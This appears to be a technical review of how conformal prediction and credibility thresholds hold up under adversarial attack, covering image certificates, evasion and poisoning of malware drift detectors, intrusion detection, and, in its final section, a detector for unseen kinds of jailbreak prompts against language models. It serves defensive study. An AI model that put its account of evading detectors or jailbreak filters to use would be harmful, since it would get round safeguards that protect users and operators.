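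Suppose the nearest training image of the right class is closer to the input than any image of another class, by a gap g. A change δ to the input moves its representation, and so changes each distance, by at most L‖δ‖. The label can't change if ‖δ‖ < g/(2L). On MNIST, this kind of argument gave an average certified radius of 0.86. It certified 80% of test images against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and 36% against changes of up to 1.

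That certificate covers only the label of the single nearest neighbour. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, applied a similar limit to the nonconformity score. They start with any score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the softmax probability of the candidate label, and smooth it:

1. Make many copies of the input x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
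2. Average the score for label y over the noisy copies.
3. Convert the average to S(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so their averages can't differ much. A known result about smoothing gives the exact limit:

S(x + δ, y) ≤ S(x, y) + ‖δ‖₂/σ.

Let Q be the ordinary threshold, chosen from clean calibration images so that S(x, y) ≤ Q holds for the true label with probability at least 1 − a. The defender raises the threshold to Q + r/σ and puts every label that scores no higher into the prediction set. If the true label scored at most Q before the attack, it scores at most Q + r/σ after any ℓ2 change of size r or less. The set therefore still contains the true label with probability at least 1 − a. This holds however the attacker chooses the change, because the proof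 applies exchangeability only to the clean image and uses the smoothing limit to bound how much the attack can raise the score.

### A worked example

With a = 0.1, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the threshold rises by 0.5. If 10% of calibration images give their true label an average probability below 0.30, the ordinary threshold is an average score of 0.70, and Q = Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.52. Adding 0.5 gives 1.02, which corresponds to an average score of 0.85. A label therefore needs an average probability of about 0.30 to enter the ordinary set, but only about 0.15 to enter the widened set.

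The table covers four invented photographs of cats. Each pair gives the average probabilities for "cat" and "dog", and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other labels. The attacked values are all within the limit for r = 0.125.

| Photograph | Before attack | As submitted | Credibility threshold of 0.1 | Widened set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear cat, attacked | 0.92, 0.05 | 0.82, 0.12 | Accepts "cat" | Cat |
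| Doubtful cat, attacked | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.27, 0.58 | Accepts "dog" | Cat and dog |
| Dog-like cat, attacked | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.13, 0.79 | Accepts "dog" | Dog |
| Fairly clear cat, not attacked | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.20 | Accepts "cat" | Cat and dog |

The attack on the doubtful cat gives "dog" enough credibility to pass. The widened set keeps "cat" as a second plausible label but doesn't prevent the attack. The dog-like cat is one of the 10% of images whose true label was already outside the ordinary set, so the proof doesn't cover it.

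### Why the certificate needs a single-label rule

A defender can choose to accept only inputs whose widened set contains exactly one label. That label is wrong only if the set has left out the true one. If coverage under attack is at least 1 − a, this happens with probability at most a, so the share of inputs on which the defender accepts a wrong label is at most a. In the example, this rule rejects the doubtful cat, whereas the credibility threshold accepts it as a dog.

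A conformal prediction set at significance level t contains a single label when credibility is above t and every other label has a p-value of at most t. Confidence is then at least 1 − t. An attacker can raise the credibility of a wrong label, but to make it the only label in the set, the attacker must also lower the true label's p-value to t or below, and the certificate limits how far that p-value can fall.

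The protection is weaker than it may sound. The limit of a applies to wrong answers as a share of all inputs, not of accepted inputs. If a = 0.1 and the defence accepts 40% of inputs, a quarter of the accepted answers could be wrong. The limit is also an average over images drawn in the same way as the calibration data. An attacker who knows the model and can choose the starting image can look for one like the dog-like cat and submit only that.

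Smoothing also ensures that a change of size r can lower a wrong label's score by at most r/σ, which makes it possible to certify credibility itself on some images. If every wrong label is outside the widened set for the clean image, no attack within the radius can bring one inside the ordinary set. For the clear cat, "dog" would have had to start at about 0.15 to reach a credibility of 0.1, but it started at 0.05. A tester with labelled clean images can count how many meet this condition, but the coverage guarantee does not set a minimum for that number.

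### The price in larger sets and more rejections

Gendler and colleagues tested the method with a target coverage of 90%, using a radius of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.25 on ImageNet. The table gives coverage under attack when the score is one minus the softmax probability.

| Dataset | Ordinary score and threshold | Smoothed score, ordinary threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.3% | 86.8% |
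| CIFAR-100 | 29.2% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet | 38.0% | 88.1% |

With the widened threshold as well, coverage was slightly above 90% on all three datasets. Most of the improvement came from smoothing and training the network on noisy images, and widening the threshold added only a few points. The guarantee still requires the widening, because the attacks tested may not have been the strongest possible.

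The widened threshold produced larger sets than the smoothed score alone, which produced larger sets than the ordinary method. A larger set is often still useful to someone choosing among its labels, but a single-label rule rejects an input if its set contains even one extra label. The fairly clear cat in the worked example is falsely rejected for this reason. The usual guarantee that a threshold of 0.1 rejects at most about 10% of legitimate inputs doesn't apply to this rule, because coverage guarantees don't limit the number of labels in a set.

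The certified changes are also small. An ℓ2 change of 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.6 of a brightness level. The attacks in most of the CIFAR-10 tests above allow changes of up to 8 levels per value, which can give an ℓ2 norm of 1.7. With σ = 0.25, covering a change that large would raise the threshold by about 7 instead of 0.5, and almost every label would enter the set.

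In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) report that the method lost its target coverage on CIFAR-100 in preliminary trials with changes of up to 8 levels. This is consistent with the proof if the ℓ2 norm of those changes exceeded the certified radius.

### Tighter and cheaper certificates

The 2022 proof assumes an exact average over the noise, but the experiments estimated it from 256 noisy copies, or 64 on ImageNet. Gendler and colleagues left the estimation error for later work. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) corrected the method so that its guarantee holds in practice. It also made the prediction sets much smaller by transforming the scores after training and by including set size in the training objective.

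Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy per input. They don't bound the score of each label. Instead, they add noise once to every calibration image and once to the new input, run ordinary conformal prediction, and bound how far its coverage can fall. If ordinary coverage is 1 − a, coverage under an ℓ2 attack of size r is at least

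Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ).

With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a 90% target guarantees only 78% under attack. To guarantee 90%, the defender has to aim for 96.3% on clean inputs, which means lowering the p-value threshold from 0.1 to 0.037 and letting more labels into the set. For an ℓ2 radius of 1.7, the threshold would have to be around one in a million, so the method that needs less computation doesn't make it much easier to certify against large attacks.

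The sets were about as large as those of BinCP, a leading smoothing method that needs roughly 70 to 110 noisy copies per input. Using fewer copies matters most for large models, where each one takes a lot of computation. But the guarantee holds only on average over the noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed, so the defender should draw new noise for each input. Even then, an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets another chance with each new draw.

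Lipschitz networks limit how much the output can change when the input changes, which can avoid the need for random noise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes two uses for these limits. A defender can build robust sets, which may be unnecessarily large on clean data, or keep the ordinary sets and use extra held-out data to calculate the range within which their coverage must stay under attack. The second option adds no labels to the sets, but the defender has to accept the minimum coverage that the calculation gives.

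### Calibrating on attacked images

The defender can instead attack the calibration images before computing their scores, which takes less computation. If the defender uses the same attack as the real attacker, at the same strength, calibration and test images are exchangeable again and the ordinary guarantee holds. But the defender doesn't know which attack the real attacker will use, or at what strength.

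Qian and Xing studied what happens when the strengths differ. They attacked CIFAR-10 calibration images with changes of up to 8 levels, aimed for 90% coverage, and varied the strength of adversarial training. The table gives coverage and mean set size for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, under three strengths of test attack.

| Training limit | Test attack of 2 levels | Test attack of 8 levels | Test attack of 14 levels |
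| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 93.0%, 8.0 labels | 89.3%, 8.0 labels | 85.2%, 7.9 labels |
| 4 levels | 93.6%, 4.3 | 90.7%, 4.4 | 86.1%, 4.4 |
| 8 levels | 91.3%, 3.0 | 91.4%, 2.7 | 89.9%, 3.0 |
| 12 levels | 70.7%, 1.2 | 90.0%, 1.1 | 92.0%, 1.1 |
| 16 levels | 67.1%, 1.8 | 90.3%, 1.5 | 94.1%, 1.3 |

Without adversarial training, the sets contained eight of the ten labels, so a single-label rule would reject almost every input. Training reduced the sets to nearly one label, so the rule would reject far fewer inputs, but the networks trained at 12 and 16 levels did worst against the weakest attack. With training at 12 levels, 29% of the sets missed the true label when the attacker changed pixels by at most 2 levels, and most of those sets probably contained a single wrong label.

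Coverage rose as the attacks got stronger, when it should have fallen. The attacks used in training, calibration and testing were all versions of the single-step fast gradient sign method. The heavily trained networks may have learned to recognise the pattern this attack adds, which depends on the true label, making strongly attacked images easier to classify. If so, the prediction sets wouldn't stay small against an attacker who uses many steps. The results are good evidence that calibration on one attack can fail on another, even on a weaker version of the same attack.

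### Attacks that enlarge the sets

The single-label rule also gives an attacker a new target. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* introduces OPSA, an attack that tries to make prediction sets as large as possible. It maximises

Σₖ σ((fₖ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)) / T),

where fₖ is the network's output for label k, y is the true label, T is a temperature and σ is here the sigmoid function. The sum roughly counts the labels that score at least as well as the true one. Any set that includes the true label must include those labels too, so the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's threshold.

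The same paper reports results for networks trained against this attack. The table gives mean set sizes for changes of up to 8 levels at a target coverage of 90%. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, OPSA attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, OPSA attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.2 | 4.5 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
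| TRADES | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| OPSA | 1.2 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 32.1 |

Training against the attack helped on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it did about as well as TRADES. Coverage stayed near 90% because the calibration images had undergone the same attack as the test images. These figures are not certified.

A mean set size of 3.1 doesn't determine how many inputs a single-label rule would reject. With ten classes, up to 77% of the sets could contain one label if the rest contained all ten. But an attacker who wants to block legitimate inputs or overwhelm human reviewers only has to add one label to each set, which should be easier than making the sets as large as possible.

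### Certifying the credibility threshold itself

Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, could in principle guarantee a limit on the share of missed attacks, which a credibility threshold does not. It sets a threshold that keeps the average of some loss below a target, as long as making the threshold stricter never increases the loss. A defender could assign a loss of 1 to each calibration image that an attack within radius r could turn into an accepted wrong answer, and 0 to the others. The average loss would then be the share of missed attacks.

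*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as the need to find the worst possible loss for every calibration point. Robust risk control depends on these losses, and finding them is itself a certification problem. The defender could estimate them cautiously with Gendler and colleagues' smoothing limit, counting a loss as 1 unless every wrong label stays outside the widened set. This would require a second calibration set, because the first is already used to compute the p-values.

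Zargarbashi and colleagues extended their one-copy method to risk control and demonstrated it on image segmentation, where a model labels each pixel. No published work appears to have applied the idea to credibility, so it is unclear how many legitimate inputs a credibility threshold set this way would have to reject.

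## How well does credibility work on malware and other data outside image tests?

Credibility has worked well on malware that changes gradually over the years. When Barbero and colleagues used it to reject doubtful predictions about Android apps, the classifier's average F1 score rose from 0.44–0.48 to 0.76–0.95. The people who wrote that malware were real adversaries, but they weren't trying to get a high credibility score. In the few later studies where attackers altered malware or network traffic, conformal checks sometimes failed badly, even though none of the attackers knew the threshold.

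### Checking the classifier's label

Malware classifiers go out of date because malware writers keep changing their programs, a problem called concept drift. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to detect this drift before the classifier starts making many mistakes. It uses conformal evaluation, where credibility is the p-value of the label chosen by a separate classifier. The p-value compares the new program only with earlier programs in the chosen class, and each class has its own threshold.

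The Android tests used a classifier that separates malware from legitimate apps with a linear boundary. An app's nonconformity score is higher the closer the app lies to the boundary. Suppose ten legitimate calibration apps lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0, and the threshold for the "legitimate" label is 0.3. These new apps all fall on the legitimate side:

| Distance from the boundary | Calibration apps at least as close | Credibility | Decision |
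| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | Reject |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 | Accept |
| 3.5 | 10 | 1.0 | Accept |

The last app gets the highest possible credibility, even though it lies further out than any legitimate app in the calibration set.

Jordaney (2019) explains in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* how Transcend sets its thresholds. The analyst chooses either how accurate the accepted predictions should be or how many programs the team can inspect, and a search finds the thresholds that do best on the other measure. These thresholds therefore aren't based on a chosen false rejection rate, unlike those in the conformal guarantee. That guarantee wouldn't hold for long anyway, because new programs aren't exchangeable with old ones.

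An early test shows the method at its best. Jordaney trained a classifier to sort Windows malware into families but left out one family, Tracur. The Tracur programs got p-values close to zero for every known family, although the classifier sometimes gave a wrong family a probability above 0.5.

Another early test trained the classifier on one collection of Android apps and tested it on another. Barbero and colleagues argue that this made drift too easy to detect. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the malware in the two collections differed by 697, compared with an average of 190 between the training and test periods in their own data.

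### Four years of Android apps

Transcendent, first posted in 2020, is an improved version of Transcend. Barbero and colleagues evaluated it on 232,848 legitimate and 26,387 malicious apps dating from January 2014 to December 2018. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps, then tested on apps from each of the next 48 months without retraining.

The original method retrains the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. They replaced it with three cheaper versions:

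- The approximate version leaves out a tenth of the training data at a time and pools the resulting p-values.
- The single-split version holds back one calibration set, as DkNN does. It took 11.5 hours.
- The voting version trains ten classifiers, each with its own calibration set, and accepts a prediction if more than half of them do.

The table gives F1 over the 48 months. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of apps labelled as malware that really are malware, and recall R is the share of malware that the classifier labels as malware.

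| Predictions | Approximate | Single split | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, without rejection | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Kept, using credibility | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Kept, using credibility and confidence | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Kept, using output probability | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Rejected, using credibility | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Rejected, using output probability | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

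Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing within a year. Rejecting predictions with low credibility kept F1 above 0.8 for two years in the approximate and single-split versions. Rejecting by output probability barely helped, and in the single-split version it lowered F1 slightly from the 0.41 scored without rejection.

The gap between credibility and output probability is puzzling. With one classifier and one calibration set, credibility rises with distance from the boundary, and so usually does the output probability. Within each predicted class, any credibility threshold should therefore have a matching probability threshold that keeps the same apps. If so, the difference between 0.76 and 0.39 comes from the choice of thresholds, and credibility adds no information beyond the probability. The search may have chosen poor probability thresholds because it tried random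 values between 0 and 1. That suits p-values, which are spread over the whole range, but it could miss the useful cut-offs if most probabilities are close to 1.

### How many apps were rejected?

Barbero and colleagues tuned the thresholds to reject less than 15% of apps, or about 20 a day. As the malware drifted, average rejections rose to 26 a day, just under a fifth of the apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so the load looks manageable, at least for a dataset of this size. Thresholds tuned to reject as little as possible kept the rejection rate below 10%, but let through more mistakes.

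They interpret the F1 of zero for rejected apps as showing that the classifier would have got all of them wrong, but this is only true of the rejected malware, because F1 ignores legitimate apps that the classifier labels correctly. The defence rejected 26 apps a day, or about 38,600 over four years. The whole dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were legitimate. F1 doesn't measure how many of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

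### Windows programs and PDF files

The Windows test used 117,090 programs from 2017, with five months for training and the rest for testing. Drifting malware increased sharply in the sixth month. Filtering by credibility rejected more programs in response and let through no additional errors, whereas filtering by output probability failed to handle the increase and tended to reject many correct predictions. In a smaller version of the test, with a tenth of the training data, F1 was between 0.45 and 0.70 without rejection and between 0.94 and 1.00 on kept predictions.

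The PDF test covered 188,955 files from five weeks in 2012, with features designed to stay stable over time. The nonconformity score was the share of decision trees that disagreed with the majority. Rejecting predictions with low credibility raised F1 on the remaining ones to 1.0, and nearly all the rejected predictions were wrong. Output probability also worked much better here than on the Android apps, so credibility has less of an advantage when the data don't drift much.

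*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) tested a larger shift. The training data were ordinary Windows programs, and the test data were mostly packed malware, whose code is compressed or encrypted. With a nonconformity score based on one model's probabilities, the incorrect acceptance rate was 22.8%. Using the uncertainty of several neural networks instead reduced it to 16%. Malware writers do use packing to hide from scanners, but they didn't design these programs to fool either score.

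### Why drift is an easier test than an attack

Malware authors change their programs to get past the detectors they face at the time. Most have never seen the defender's calibration set, so the credibility of their new programs is largely accidental. A test on past malware therefore measures how often programs score high by chance, not how often an attacker who can compute the score would succeed.

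The nonconformity score in the Android tests would make this attacker's job easier. In the ten-app example, a malicious app that has just crossed the boundary, to a distance of 0.6, is rejected, but moving it further in the same direction raises its credibility to 0.3 at a distance of 0.8 and to 1.0 at 3.0. The attacker only has to continue the attack that fooled the classifier, as far as they can without breaking the program, whereas attackers on images sometimes have to balance two conflicting aims.

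Jordaney noted that malware designed to look legitimate tends to get high p-values for the wrong label. But Barbero and colleagues tested only drift, and later work has often done the same. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) examines how well Android malware classifiers reject doubtful predictions as the data drift. A reviewer of an earlier version suggested that the paper also discuss how adversaries could exploit the confidence scores.

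In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li (2021) compared drift with deliberate attacks. Li built 24 Android malware detectors by combining four existing ones with six methods of calibrating their probabilities. The detectors' uncertainty estimates helped with drift but could not cope with evasion attacks. The study concerns predictive uncertainty in general, not credibility, but it shows that success against drift doesn't imply success against attacks.

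### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot, a co-designer of DkNN, tested two malware drift detectors, Transcendent and CADE. They say they know of no earlier attack on such a detector. CADE measures how far a program lies from the centre of each class in a representation learned by a neural network.

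The attacker knew only 10% of the training programs and practised on substitute models. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the malware as legitimate and the drift detector didn't rank it among the 500 most unusual programs, which a human would inspect. Those 500 made up about 8% of the new programs in the Windows dataset and 12% in the Android one. Transcendent ranked programs by credibility multiplied by confidence.

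Against the classifier alone, the attacks succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time, and larger changes generally worked better. The two drift detectors then behaved differently:

- With CADE, making an already large change even larger could reduce the success rate, because the program no longer resembled anything in the training data.
- With Transcendent, large changes aimed at the classifier worked better than they did with CADE. A program can lie far from all legitimate software and still be deep on the legitimate side of the boundary, like the app at 3.5 in the example.

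Transcendent was easiest to evade when it used the malware classifier's own last hidden layer, and harder to evade when it used CADE's representation, which was trained to keep malware and legitimate programs far apart. A defender could also use CADE's distance as the nonconformity score, so that programs unlike any known class would get low credibility.

The attacker in this study attacked a substitute classifier or a substitute for CADE's network without using the credibility score, and the altered malware still often got past Transcendent. An attacker who targeted the score directly should do at least as well, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

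They also studied an attacker who plants altered but harmless programs in the data used for retraining. This attack is a particular risk for drift detectors because defenders often retrain on the programs that look most unusual. When the detector used CADE's network, planting more programs sometimes backfired because the network moved the altered programs further from the legitimate ones as it learned to tell them apart.

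### Network traffic

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* tests language models fine-tuned to classify records of network connections. It uses prediction sets with a target coverage of 95%, and a record goes to a human unless its set contains exactly one label.

Random changes to the features that an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent, were enough to break the coverage guarantee. Coverage fell to about 84% on one dataset, 36% to 39% on another and 8% to 9% on a third. Calibrating on traffic altered in the same way restored coverage to about 95%, but the prediction sets for the second dataset then contained, on average, more than four of the five possible labels.

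A stronger attacker could query the model's score for the true label and choose the most damaging of 20 alterations. This attack reduced coverage on the second dataset to between 76% and 88%, even after recalibration. On the third dataset, RT-IoT2022, models that used all the features were 99% accurate on clean traffic. Under attack, their accuracy was at most 12% and their coverage at most 0.6%.

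The set sizes suggest that a credibility threshold of 0.05 would have accepted most of the attacked RT-IoT2022 records for one model. A label enters the set only if its p-value is above 0.05, so the threshold would accept any record with a label in its set. On clean traffic, the sets contained about 0.95 labels on average, so few can have held more than one. Under attack, the average for that model was still 0.80, so about four in five attacked records probably got a single label, which was almost always wrong. The attacker didn't know the threshold and had only tried to make the true label look unlikely.

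The paper's remedy is to use only features that the attacker can't change, directly or indirectly. If an attack leaves all of the model's inputs the same, each label's p-value also stays the same, so credibility can't rise, however much the attacker knows. None of 180 attempted attacks changed the inputs. Accuracy on clean traffic fell to 86–92%.

This protection is exact, unlike the limits that smoothing gives for images, where an attacker can usually alter any pixel. But it depends on a correct list of features. The list for RT-IoT2022 includes connection duration, which a real attacker could probably change by sending data more slowly.

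### Jailbreak prompts

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values to look for new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to make a language model give a harmful answer. The calibration data are known attacks, not legitimate prompts, so a low p-value means that a prompt doesn't resemble a particular known kind of attack.

For each known kind of attack, the main detector, Persist-3, measures how far a prompt's hidden representation lies from the average for that kind, converts the distance to a p-value, and averages −log p over the last ten prompts. A single odd prompt has little effect, since one p-value of 0.01 and nine of 0.5 give an average of only 1.1, whereas ten p-values of 0.1 give 2.3. The detector raises an alarm if the averages for all known kinds of attack are above a threshold three times in a row.

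Persist-3 had a detection rate of 46% on unseen kinds of attack. A second detector, which uses the whole history of prompts, reached 65%, but an earlier kind of attack can influence it for longer after a switch. When Qian and colleagues added either detector to one of two existing jailbreak filters, the combination flagged 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

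An attacker could raise these p-values only by making new prompts resemble known attacks, which existing filters are more likely to catch. That could make this detector harder to evade than an ordinary credibility check, where the attacker imitates legitimate inputs. The reported detection rates don't measure this, because the unseen attacks were existing methods left out of calibration, not prompts written to evade the detector.
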